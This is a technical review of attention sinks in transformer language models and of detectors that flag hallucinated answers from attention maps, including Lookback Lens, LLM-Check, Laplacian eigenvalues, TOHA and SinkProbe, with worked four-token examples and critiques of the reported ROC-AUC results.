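The first term in the brackets comes from the sink's overlap with itself and is always positive. The second comes from its overlap with the other tokens and is negative here. In the first example, where $s^2$ is 0.04 and $g$ is −0.04, the positive term outweighs the negative one when the sink has more than half of the attention. The sink's contribution is −1% when its share is 0.3 and +12% when its share is 0.7, although the angle between the sink and the other tokens is the same in both cases.

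The measured average uses the version of contribution weights that covers all heads, so it also depends on how the sink's term lines up with the outputs of other heads. The average also covers many positions, and the sink may still contribute negatively at some of them. The negative cosines show that the sink's value vector points against the other tokens' value vectors, but they don't show that the sink usually opposes the attention output.

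### Passive sinks, active sinks and a brake on mixing

On the passive account, a sink is only what Su and colleagues call "a numerical reservoir" for surplus attention. If so, blocking attention to the sink should damage the model, but setting the sink's value vector to zero should not. The no-op-like sinks in vision models fit both predictions. The shrinking test on Llama contradicts the second, at least for the model as a whole.

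Cunningham and Cirone's active account predicts damage in both cases, so blocking tests cannot distinguish the two accounts. Deleting the sink's vector can show that it matters, but it would also matter if it were only a constant bias. An experiment would have to change the vector's direction while keeping its length to show that the effect depends on opposition.

A third account, which Cunningham and Cirone credit to Barbero and colleagues (2025), is that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer blends tokens' vectors, and too much blending over many layers could make them hard to tell apart. A sink slows the blending by reducing the other tokens' share of attention to $1-a$. This works even if the sink's value vector is zero, so the account is compatible with the passive account and explains why a no-op would be useful. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026)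 also connect sinks to "compression valleys", layers in which the tokens' representations become less varied.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different maximum text lengths and found that length had little effect on the sink rate. The rate was 42.1% with up to 256 tokens, 46.3% with up to 1,024 and 46.0% with up to 4,096. If preventing over-mixing in long texts were the main reason for sinks, we would expect training on longer texts to produce more of them.

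Removing the short contexts had a much larger effect. When Sun and colleagues calculated the training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink rate fell to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. With positions from 2,048 to 6,144, the rate was 5.8% and perplexity 10.0. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by reducing the influence of distant ones. Sinks still limit mixing in this account, but training develops them mostly for predictions from short contexts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the need for sinks simply grows with the amount of text.

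### Models built to have few sinks

Interventions on a trained model show what that model depends on, but testing whether models need sinks at all requires training one that has an alternative. Gated attention provides an alternative because its learned factors, here between 0 and 1, let a head reduce its output directly. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next, a large production model, uses the same mechanism.

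In the gate comparison by Sun and colleagues, the perplexities and sink rates were as follows:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| A factor for each entry of the output, set by the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% |
| A factor for each head, set by the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| One factor shared by all heads, set by the current hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% |
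| A fixed factor for each entry | 10.1 | 42.2% |

The gate with one factor per head is especially useful for deciding between the passive and active accounts, because it can shorten a head's output but cannot change its direction or subtract anything from it. If cancelling a shared direction were essential to language modelling, we would expect this gate to be a poor substitute for sinks. The model might still do the cancelling elsewhere, for example in its feed-forward networks or by combining several heads, but Sun and colleagues did not check for this.

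Kim and colleagues examined what a gate with a separate factor for each entry removes from the attention output of a Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters. They broke the output down into patterns across tokens and compared patterns that closely matched the sink's column in the attention map with those that did not. The gate left 4.7% of the squared size of the sink-like patterns and 4.4% of the others, so it shrank both by about the same amount. After they rescaled each entry to remove this overall shrinkage, the sink-like patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others 94.5%. When they replaced the gate's factors at each position with their average, these figures rose to 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore weakens sink-like patterns more than others once the overall shrinkage is removed, and most of this selective effect depends on treating the entries differently. It's unclear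 whether a model benefits from this selectivity, because perplexity differed little between the first two gates in the table above.

Changing softmax is another way to avoid sinks. Gu and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, and Sun and colleagues list several other replacements, including "softmax-off-by-one", which adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can sum to less than 1. This is equivalent to giving every head an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of exactly zero. Such a model has a purely passive sink built in, so comparing it with an ordinary model would test whether the direction of a sink's value vector is useful to the model.

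Low sink rates can also be a symptom of poor training. In the ungated models of Sun and colleagues, the lowest learning rate reduced the sink rate to 18.6% and raised perplexity to 11.8. The gated models have even fewer sinks and no loss of quality, so the ungated runs alone don't show that sinks improve a model. More likely, a well-trained ordinary transformer learns to use sinks because it has no better way to make a head's output small.

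Removing one kind of sink can also produce more of another. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with and without gating. Gating reduced no-op-like sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was 61.0% with gating and 60.2% without. Adding a separate channel for shared information, along with a penalty for sending it through attention, reduced broadcast-like sinks in the gated model to 0.53 per image. The same channel and penalty without gating left the fewest broadcast-like sinks, 0.04 per image, but lowered accuracy to 54.9%.

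So a gate can replace the no-op, but it doesn't provide a way to share information. It isn't known whether gated language models also develop broadcast sinks, and a sink rate calculated only for the first token would miss any that formed elsewhere. The success of gating is no reason to remove sinks from models already trained with ordinary softmax, because their other weights developed around the sinks, and blocking the sinks can still ruin the predictions.

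## Turning attention maps into features for hallucination detection

An attention-only detector uses no value vectors, so it has to rely on a statistical pattern in the attention weights, which may be distributed differently when a model hallucinates. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure that difference, but they disagree about which weights to use and how hallucination affects them.

A probe needs the same number of inputs for every answer, but attention maps grow with the text. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps, which for a text of 200 tokens contain about 20.6 million weights on and below the diagonal. Every method therefore reduces each map to one number or a few. To compare them, take one head and a text of four tokens, where tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 are the answer:

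$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each column from the diagonal down gives sink scores of 0.775, 0.133, 0.2 and 0.1, so token 1 is a strong sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* proposes SinkProbe, a detector that feeds the largest sink scores from each head to a probe. The paper also claims that several older detectors depend on sinks, although their inventors started from other ideas. The four-token map shows how far that claim holds for each detector.

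### Attention to the context and to the answer

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) aims to detect statements that the given context does not support. It is based on the assumption that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends less to the context and more to the text it has already generated.

Suppose the context has $N$ tokens and the model has written $t-1$ tokens of its answer. Let $a_j$ be the weight that the latest token gives to token $j$. The average weights on the context and on the answer so far are

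$$C_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j, \qquad R_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_j$$

and the lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{C_t}{C_t + R_t}$$

In the third row of the map, $C$ is 0.4 and $R$ is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.667. In the fourth row, they are 0.35 and 0.15, so the ratio is 0.7. Because the formula uses averages rather than totals, a head with uniform attention has a ratio of 0.5 regardless of how long the context and the answer are.

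The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage of the answer and passes the averages to a logistic regression. Chuang and colleagues trained it on answers by Llama-2-7B-Chat to 1,000 summarisation tasks and 2,655 questions with supporting documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its labels agreed with human judgement on 97% of 70 sampled summaries. When the passage boundaries were known in advance, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summaries. It fell to 0.85 when the detector was trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and to 0.82 when the tasks were swapped. In real use nobody marks the boundaries, so they also tested the detector on windows of eight tokens. Its ROC-AUC was then 0.87 and 0.85 on the task it was trained on, but only 0.66 on the other task.

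The SinkProbe paper prints the ratio with $R$ in the numerator instead. It also divides the weight on the answer by the length of the finished answer instead of by $t-1$. On the four-token map, this version gives 0.2 and 0.3 instead of 0.667 and 0.7. Anyone reusing code or coefficients needs to know which version they have, because a high value means attention to the answer in the SinkProbe version and attention to the context in the other.

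A sink in the prompt can make a head look grounded when it is not. Without token 1, the two ratios on the map would be 0.333 and 0.4, below the 0.5 that uniform attention gives. Similarly, if a head gives 70% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over a context of 100 tokens and an answer of 20, its ratio is 0.79, even though it draws on nothing in particular in the context. The probe can partly correct for this by learning a separate coefficient for each head.

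Each coefficient applies to a particular head, so the detector is hard to move to another model. To transfer it, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that estimated the ratios of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model from those of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-Chat. With known passage boundaries, the transferred detector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.81 on question answering, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the 13B model.

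Heads in the same position in two models may have different roles. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback values for one hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 between heads in the same position. Their detector is a neural network whose output does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. They report that it beat the best alternative by up to 14 points of ROC-AUC (on a scale of 100) on models for which it had no labelled examples.

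### Self-attention on the diagonal

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, introduced an attention score that needs no training. As the SinkProbe paper writes it, the score for one layer is the average logarithm of the weights that tokens give themselves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln a_{ii}^{(h)}$$

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the inner sum is the logarithm of the map's determinant. For the four-token map, the determinant is 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. Its logarithm is −5.52, and dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.38. The method assumes that hallucinated answers have lower scores, meaning that their tokens attend less to themselves.

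A strong sink guarantees a low score. Each row sums to 1, so a token that gives the sink a weight of $a_{i1}$ has at most $1 - a_{i1}$ left for itself. If the sink takes 0.9, the logarithm of the token's weight on itself is at most −2.3. However, a low score doesn't prove that there is a sink, because the token may be attending to other tokens.

Text length also affects the score. A head that attends uniformly gives token $i$ a self-attention weight of $1/i$, so its score is −3.64 for a text of 100 tokens and −5.91 for one of 1,000. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its correct ones, the score could separate them by length alone.

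Averaging over heads discards a lot of information. The SinkProbe paper compared the single averaged score with a probe that received each head's log-determinant separately, using four models and seven datasets. The probe's ROC-AUC was higher in all 28 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.15. Part of the gain could come from training on labelled answers, which the averaged score does not use.

### Laplacian eigenvalues

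An attention map can also be treated as a network in which tokens are the nodes and attention weights are the connection strengths. Graph theory often studies a network through its Laplacian, a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees (the total strength of their connections) minus the matrix of connections. The Laplacian's eigenvalues show, for example, whether an undirected network falls into separate parts. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used the largest eigenvalues from each head as input for a probe. They assumed that hallucinations coincide with disruptions in the flow of information between tokens, and that the Laplacian would capture these disruptions.

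In their version, a token's degree is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens, which is its sink score. For the four-token map, the Laplacian is

$$L = D - A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.225 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & -0.067 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.7 & -0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.6 & -0.1 & -0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $L$ are the numbers $\lambda$ for which the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ is zero, where $I$ is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since $L$ is triangular, this determinant is the product of the terms $l_{jj} - \lambda$. It is zero only when $\lambda$ equals one of the diagonal entries, so

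$$\lambda_j = \sigma_j - a_{jj}$$

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention, so these "spectral" features depend only on the map's column averages and diagonal. The four eigenvalues here are −0.225, −0.067, 0 and 0. The SinkProbe paper, whose first author is also Binkowski, derives the eigenvalue formula but leaves the self-attention term out of its own features.

Dropping the self-attention term can greatly change how tokens rank. The first token's self-attention is always 1, so its eigenvalue is $\sigma_1 - 1$, which is never positive. In the example, token 1 has the highest sink score but the lowest eigenvalue. If the first token of a long text has a sink score of 0.7, its eigenvalue is −0.3, and every token with a self-attention weight below 0.3 ranks above it. A method that keeps only the few largest eigenvalues will therefore often leave out the main sink. It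 will favour tokens that receive more attention from later tokens than from themselves, including sinks that form later in the text.

Subtracting self-attention from the sink score still gives better features than self-attention alone. The eigenvalues of the attention map are its diagonal entries, so a probe on those eigenvalues uses self-attention alone. The SinkProbe paper reports a higher ROC-AUC for the Laplacian than for this probe in 23 of the same 28 combinations of model and dataset, but many of the differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. Three of the five exceptions are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

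The number of features can be very large. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which reuses the method for a different detector, joins either 10 or 100 eigenvalues per head into one list, giving 10,240 or 102,400 entries for a model with 1,024 heads. Binkowski and colleagues shortened their list with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a smaller set of combinations of them.

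### Topological divergence

TOHA, a detector by Bazarova and colleagues (2025), also treats the map as a network, but it measures how closely the answer is tied to the prompt. It is designed for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where a sound answer should be grounded in the prompt. Like Lookback Lens, it is based on the assumption that hallucinated answers are less grounded.

TOHA turns each attention weight into a distance, $d_{ij} = 1 - a_{ij}$, so that strong attention means a short distance. It merges all prompt tokens into a single node and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The divergence is the total length of the tree:

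$$\text{MTopDiv}(P,R) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{MST}(P,R)} d_{ij}$$

On the four-token map, the shortest links from tokens 3 and 4 to the prompt have lengths 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The link between tokens 3 and 4 has length 0.8, so the tree doesn't use it, and the divergence is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Both links lead to token 1. Almost every answer token has a short route to a sink in the prompt, so the divergence may mostly measure attention to the sink. That would be a problem for the method's assumption, because attention to a beginning-of-text marker is weak evidence of whether the answer follows the documents.

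Sink scores still do not determine the divergence or the lookback ratio. To see this, replace the last three rows of the map with (0.7, 0.3), (0.7, 0.05, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.05, 0.15, 0.1). Every column has the same total as before, so the sink scores are identical, but the other measures change:

| Measure | First map | Second map | Relation to sink scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink scores | 0.775, 0.133, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.775, 0.133, 0.2, 0.1 | – |
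| Laplacian eigenvalues | −0.225, −0.067, 0, 0 | −0.225, −0.167, −0.05, 0 | Exact: sink score minus self-attention |
| Mean log diagonal | −1.38 | −1.22 | Attention to a sink limits self-attention |
| Lookback ratios | 0.667, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.75 | Loose: each row sums to 1 |
| Topological divergence | 0.7 | 0.6 | Loose: sinks often provide the shortest links |

The SinkProbe paper says that lookback ratios and sink scores are not algebraically related, but calls them coupled because attention that goes to a sink cannot go elsewhere. A sink in the answer lowers the lookback ratio in its original form, and a sink in the prompt raises it. The claim that older detectors depend on sinks is therefore exact for the Laplacian, apart from the self-attention term, but only a plausible interpretation for Lookback Lens and TOHA.

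### Divergence from uniform attention

Several measures from 2026 concern how concentrated or scattered the attention is. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head is from attending uniformly. He uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When one of them is uniform, it equals the highest possible entropy of the row minus its actual entropy:

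$$D_i = \ln i - H_i$$

Both answer rows of the four-token map have a divergence of 0.297. The method averages the divergence over the answer tokens to get one number per head, then trains a logistic regression on these numbers that sets many coefficients to zero.

Hallucinations may coincide with scattered attention if the model lacks the relevant knowledge and cannot identify which tokens matter. But van Dijk also suggests that hallucinations arise when a model concentrates its attention on misleading tokens. A probe can fit either pattern by giving different heads coefficients of opposite sign, so a high ROC-AUC does not show which explanation is right.

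Sinks strongly influence this measure. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens. Its divergence ranges from 4.22, if the rest of the attention is spread evenly, to 6.30, if the rest goes to one other token. With 100 tokens the minimum is only 2.62, so the same sink weight gives different values at different lengths. Van Dijk did test whether prompt or answer length alone could predict correctness. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, these predictors performed close to chance or were weakly related to correctness in the opposite direction.

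He tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The ROC-AUC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised a probe's ROC-AUC on TriviaQA slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, which suggests that many heads carry overlapping information. Replacing each head's average over the answer with its maximum reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.795.

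For Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk reports nearly the same score as Laplacian eigenvalues on TriviaQA (0.835 against 0.836) and a much higher one on TruthfulQA (0.906 against 0.829). The TruthfulQA comparison is weak because he copied the Laplacian figures from Binkowski and colleagues, who had a language model judge answers, while he used only 216 examples in a multiple-choice format and checked answers by matching text.

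### Outgoingness

Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, look for bottlenecks, places where information from many tokens has to pass through one. They began with Forman–Ricci curvature, a measure from graph theory that is low when the information a connection carries has few alternative routes. In four models answering questions from Google searches, most heads in the last layer had lower curvature for hallucinated answers. But computing the full curvature is slow for long texts, so their detector uses two faster measures, entropy and what they call outgoingness.

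A token's out-degree $d(u)$ is the total weight it gives to its neighbours, and the outgoingness of a pair of tokens is the sum of their out-degrees:

$$\text{outgoingness}(u,v) = d(u) + d(v)$$

Jalilifard and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that tokens attend mainly to themselves. Since every row sums to 1, the out-degree can vary only if it excludes self-attention. In that case $d(u) = 1 - a_{uu}$, and

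$$\text{outgoingness}(u,v) = 2 - a_{uu} - a_{vv}$$

For tokens 3 and 4 of the first map, this is 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. So outgoingness summarises the diagonal, as the LLM-Check score does, and has the same indirect relation to sinks. The detector takes the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of outgoingness in each head and the entropy of the head's whole map.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers had higher outgoingness and more scattered attention. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, both measures barely changed, but most heads had higher self-attention during hallucinations. By the formula above, higher self-attention should lower outgoingness, so the changes may have been too small to show up in the averages. Adding average self-attention to the features improved the results for these two models.

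Jalilifard and colleagues report a higher ROC-AUC than with Laplacian eigenvalues, though their detector was least successful on Qwen3-32B. The pattern differs between models, which is a problem for any simple rule. For example, the LLM-Check score assumes that "hallucinating models attend less to themselves", which would fit Llama and Mistral but be backwards for Phi-4 and Qwen.

### Dispersion across layers

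More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, consider how entropy changes from layer to layer. They expect it to be stable when a model reasons soundly and erratic when the reasoning fails. At each step of the answer, they average the entropy over the heads of each layer, which gives $E_l$ for layer $l$, and take the standard deviation over the $L$ layers:

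$$\text{dispersion} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(E_l - \bar{E})^2}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average over all layers. Three layers with average entropies of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 have a dispersion of 0.16. The name "temporal attention dispersion" is misleading, because the formula measures variation over layers at one moment, not over time.

Sinks could also explain much of this variation. A strong sink lowers a layer's entropy, so the dispersion depends partly on how much the layers differ in their use of sinks. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the lowest layers differ from those above them in this way.

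The evidence for dispersion itself is thin. More and Pawar tested two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and compared a set of attention features with measures of output confidence. The attention features raised the ROC-AUC by 0.009 to 0.076, reaching at most 0.70. But the set also included average and maximum entropy and a measure of attention confidence, and they did not test dispersion alone. The largest gain came from only 254 problems.

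*Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* looks at how attention changes during generation. It treats attention as a signal and extracts the high-frequency part, meaning the rapid local changes that an average would smooth out.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models receive an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small patch, followed by a written instruction. They typically hallucinate by mentioning an object that is not in the image. Detectors can compare the attention from an object word to the image with the attention from that word to the text.

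Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, argue that a model which ignores the image infers new objects from what it has already written. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the weights that the object's token $k$ gives to earlier output tokens and averages over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$\text{PAS}_k = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} a_{kj}^{(h)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of input tokens. A high score indicates a hallucination. The method needs no training and by default uses the first layer, where a sink may take less of the attention. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.85 over three models and two image collections.

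Other detectors sum the attention to the whole image. In April 2026, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, showed how sinks mislead such sums. A hallucinated word may attend strongly to an irrelevant patch, or weakly to many patches, and still reach a high total. Their remedy is to examine where the attention falls. They keep the 10% of patches with the most attention, group adjacent ones and discard very small groups as probable sinks. If the remaining groups hold a total weight of $m_g$, and $\hat{H}$ is the entropy of attention over the other 90% of patches, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

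$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m_g)\,\hat{H}$$

This Attention Dispersion Score is low when the attention forms a compact region, as it should for a real object. A linear classifier using the score from every layer achieved F1 values (which combine precision and recall) of 0.73 to 0.77 on three models. Nguyen and colleagues report up to 90% accuracy for their full detector, which uses hidden states as well as attention. Even after the filter discards a sink, the weight on that sink still lowers $m_g$, which can make a real object look less well grounded.

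The Prelim Attention Score treats high attention to earlier output as a sign of hallucination, but this may not hold throughout a sentence. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens leading up to an object word and found less attention to earlier output before hallucinated objects. They averaged attention over all layers and over the number of output tokens, whereas Hoang-Xuan and colleagues summed the weights in one layer at the object word itself, so both results can be correct. But a detector based on high attention could fail if applied a few tokens too early.

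## Training a detector on sink scores and checking the value-norm claim

SinkProbe is a logistic regression trained only on sink scores, so its results show how much a detector can learn from a few column averages of each attention map. Jakub Binkowski, Kamil Adamczewski and Tomasz Kajdanowicz presented it in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They also claim that the probe relies mostly on sinks with large value norms, which is surprising because sinks usually have short value vectors and the probe receives no value vectors. The detector could work well even if this explanation is wrong, so the results and the claim need separate checks.

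### From answers to predictions

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz collected training examples by having four models answer the questions in seven datasets and saving each answer with its attention maps. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5 (4 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion). The datasets were TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, NQ-Open (general-knowledge questions), SQuADv2 (questions about passages), UMWP (mathematical word problems) and HaluEvalQA (a benchmark for evaluating hallucinations).

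GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the result. The researchers also inspected a random sample of GPT-4.1's labels by hand. A hallucination here is therefore an answer that disagrees with the reference. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz describe the problems in UMWP as university-level, but the study that introduced the dataset was about unanswerable problems, so a hallucination on UMWP may instead be an answer to an unanswerable problem.

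The study excluded answers longer than 2,048 tokens and answers that GPT-4.1 could not verify. On HaluEvalQA, this removed 2,468 of 10,000 answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 34 by Mistral-Nemo. The results for the Llama models therefore leave out up to a quarter of the answers on some datasets, and the set of questions differs slightly between models.

The next step is to compute the sink score of every token in the prompt and the answer for each head. The published formula numbers tokens from 1 but divides by $T - i$, which is correct only if the numbering starts at 0.

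SinkProbe then sorts each head's scores from largest to smallest and keeps the top $k$. In the four-token map from the previous section, the scores were 0.775, 0.133, 0.2 and 0.1, so with $k = 2$ the probe receives 0.775 and 0.2 from that head. The method discards the tokens' positions and identities.

Joining the top scores of all heads gives one list for each answer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, so with $k = 10$ the list has

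$$28 \times 24 \times 10 = 6{,}720$$

numbers. The length of this list doesn't depend on the length of the text, although the scores in it can.

Finally, a logistic regression turns the list $z$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_m \beta_m z_m)}}$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_m$. If a coefficient is positive, a higher sink score makes the probe more likely to report a hallucination. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz weighted the examples to give both classes equal total influence. On GSM8K, Phi-3.5 gave 138 wrong answers and 1,019 correct ones, so each wrong answer counted about seven times as much as a correct one. $p$ is therefore useful for ranking answers but isn't the actual probability that an answer is wrong.

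The sink scores average over the whole text, so SinkProbe can assess an answer only after the model has finished it, and the scores can't show what happened right before an error. But in a summary for general readers on ICML's page for SinkProbe, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz write that attention gets trapped on specific words right before a model hallucinates, and that sink scores establish "a direct link" between the two. In the conclusion of the full study, they describe the scores more cautiously as a correlational signal.

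### Computing sink scores without storing the maps

SinkProbe requires attention weights, which fast inference software normally discards. FlashAttention, the standard fast method, computes attention in small tiles and never stores the whole map. Saving the maps of one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000.

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) computes the sink scores without storing the maps. Computing a sink score means adding up the weights in a column, but softmax works along rows, so the software can't convert a row's attention scores into weights until it has processed the row's last tile and has the complete denominator. The method therefore keeps only the denominators from the ordinary pass. A second pass then recalculates every attention score, converts it into a weight and adds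 it to the total for its column.

The second pass can slow a single attention layer considerably. Computing statistics that included the column totals added 16 to 87% to the layer's running time, compared with 1 to 30% for a set that didn't need a second pass. The slowdown is smaller for a whole model. Extracting the statistics for SinkProbe and four other detectors added 16% to the running time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. On one text of 7,200 tokens, storing the maps added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes of memory, while the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes.

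These savings come partly from a change in the features. Volodichev and colleagues add up only the attention that answer tokens give, not the attention between prompt tokens. Averaging over the answer tokens in the four-token map gives scores of 0.65, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A probe trained on the original scores would need retraining, and the published results for SinkProbe don't automatically apply to this version.

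### Small gains over other attention features

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz compared SinkProbe with six other attention-based detectors using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the answers into the same five parts for every detector, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. By their count, SinkProbe had the highest average ROC-AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

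The table gives some of these results, with the standard deviation over the five tests.

| Model and dataset | SinkProbe | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UMWP | 0.879 ± 0.009 | 0.838 ± 0.017 (lookback ratios) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.883 ± 0.012 | 0.874 ± 0.013 (Laplacian eigenvalues) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEvalQA | 0.847 ± 0.008 | 0.846 ± 0.009 (topological divergence) |
| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 0.811 ± 0.036 | 0.841 ± 0.063 (lookback ratios) |
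| Llama-3.2-3B, UMWP | 0.757 ± 0.017 | 0.809 ± 0.017 (log-determinants) |

The largest gain and the largest loss both occurred on UMWP, with two models from the same family. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, topological divergence also scored 0.874, tying another competitor for second place behind SinkProbe. For Phi-3.5 on TriviaQA, SinkProbe and topological divergence are both listed at 0.866, but the listed gain of 1.3% implies about 0.877 for SinkProbe, so the tie is probably an error. If the tie is real, the count is 22 wins and one tie.

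Most of the gains were small, with a median of 1.1% of the competitor's score, or about 0.009 ROC-AUC. In 16 of the 23 wins, the margin was smaller than the standard deviation of SinkProbe's score. Averaged over all 28 combinations, SinkProbe's ROC-AUC was about 0.82, compared with 0.81 for both lookback ratios and topological divergence, and 0.80 for Laplacian eigenvalues.

The standard deviations overstate the uncertainty in these comparisons, because a difficult test part can lower every detector's score. The differences between detectors within each part would be more informative, but the published results give only averages and standard deviations. The number of wins is also hard to explain by chance. If all seven detectors were equally good, SinkProbe would be expected to come first in about four of the 28 combinations. The results aren't independent, since the models answered the same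 questions, but SinkProbe probably has a small, real advantage over the other attention features.

That advantage could be smaller than it looks because of how the researchers chose $k$. They tried nine values from 1 to 100 and reported the one with the best score on the same five test parts. They chose $k$ the same way for the two eigenvalue detectors, but lookback ratios, log-determinants and topological divergence have no $k$ to adjust. Choosing the best of nine slightly different scores raises the reported result even if the differences are random, and a small increase matters when the typical margin is 0.009. Choosing $k$ using only the training parts would have avoided this.

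The best value of $k$ was at least 25 in 25 of the 28 combinations, and it was 100, the largest value tested, in 14. Mistral-Nemo's best probe on TruthfulQA used $k = 100$, which gave it 128,000 features, each with its own coefficient, and it had only about 650 training answers. Logistic regression can still work here because training penalises large coefficients, but the risk of fitting accidental patterns is high.

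The three exceptions (Phi-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo on GSM8K) had a best $k$ of 2 or 3, and a competing method outperformed SinkProbe in each case. Each dataset supplied only about 800 to 1,300 answers, which may be too few for the longer feature lists.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz emphasise that SinkProbe nearly reaches its best performance with fewer than 10 scores per head, and that it improves most between 2 and 5. A practical detector could therefore use a small $k$. But even slightly lower performance could lose many of the narrow wins, so the count of 23 doesn't apply to such a detector.

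### What the coefficients show

To find out which scores the probe uses, the researchers trained another version with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It minimises

$$\sum_n \text{loss}_n + \frac{1}{C} \sum_m |\beta_m|$$

where the first sum measures the prediction errors over all answers and $C$ was 0.75. They analysed two models on four datasets. The feature counts match $k = 10$.

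| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B: non-zero of 6,720 | Mistral-Nemo: non-zero of 12,800 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | 58 | 110 |
| NQ-Open | 204 | 510 |
| UMWP | 228 | 177 |

A few dozen to a few hundred scores performed about as well as the full list, but these counts depend partly on the amount of data. The first sum in the formula grows with the number of answers and the penalty doesn't, so larger datasets usually allow more non-zero coefficients. The two smaller datasets, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had the fewest.

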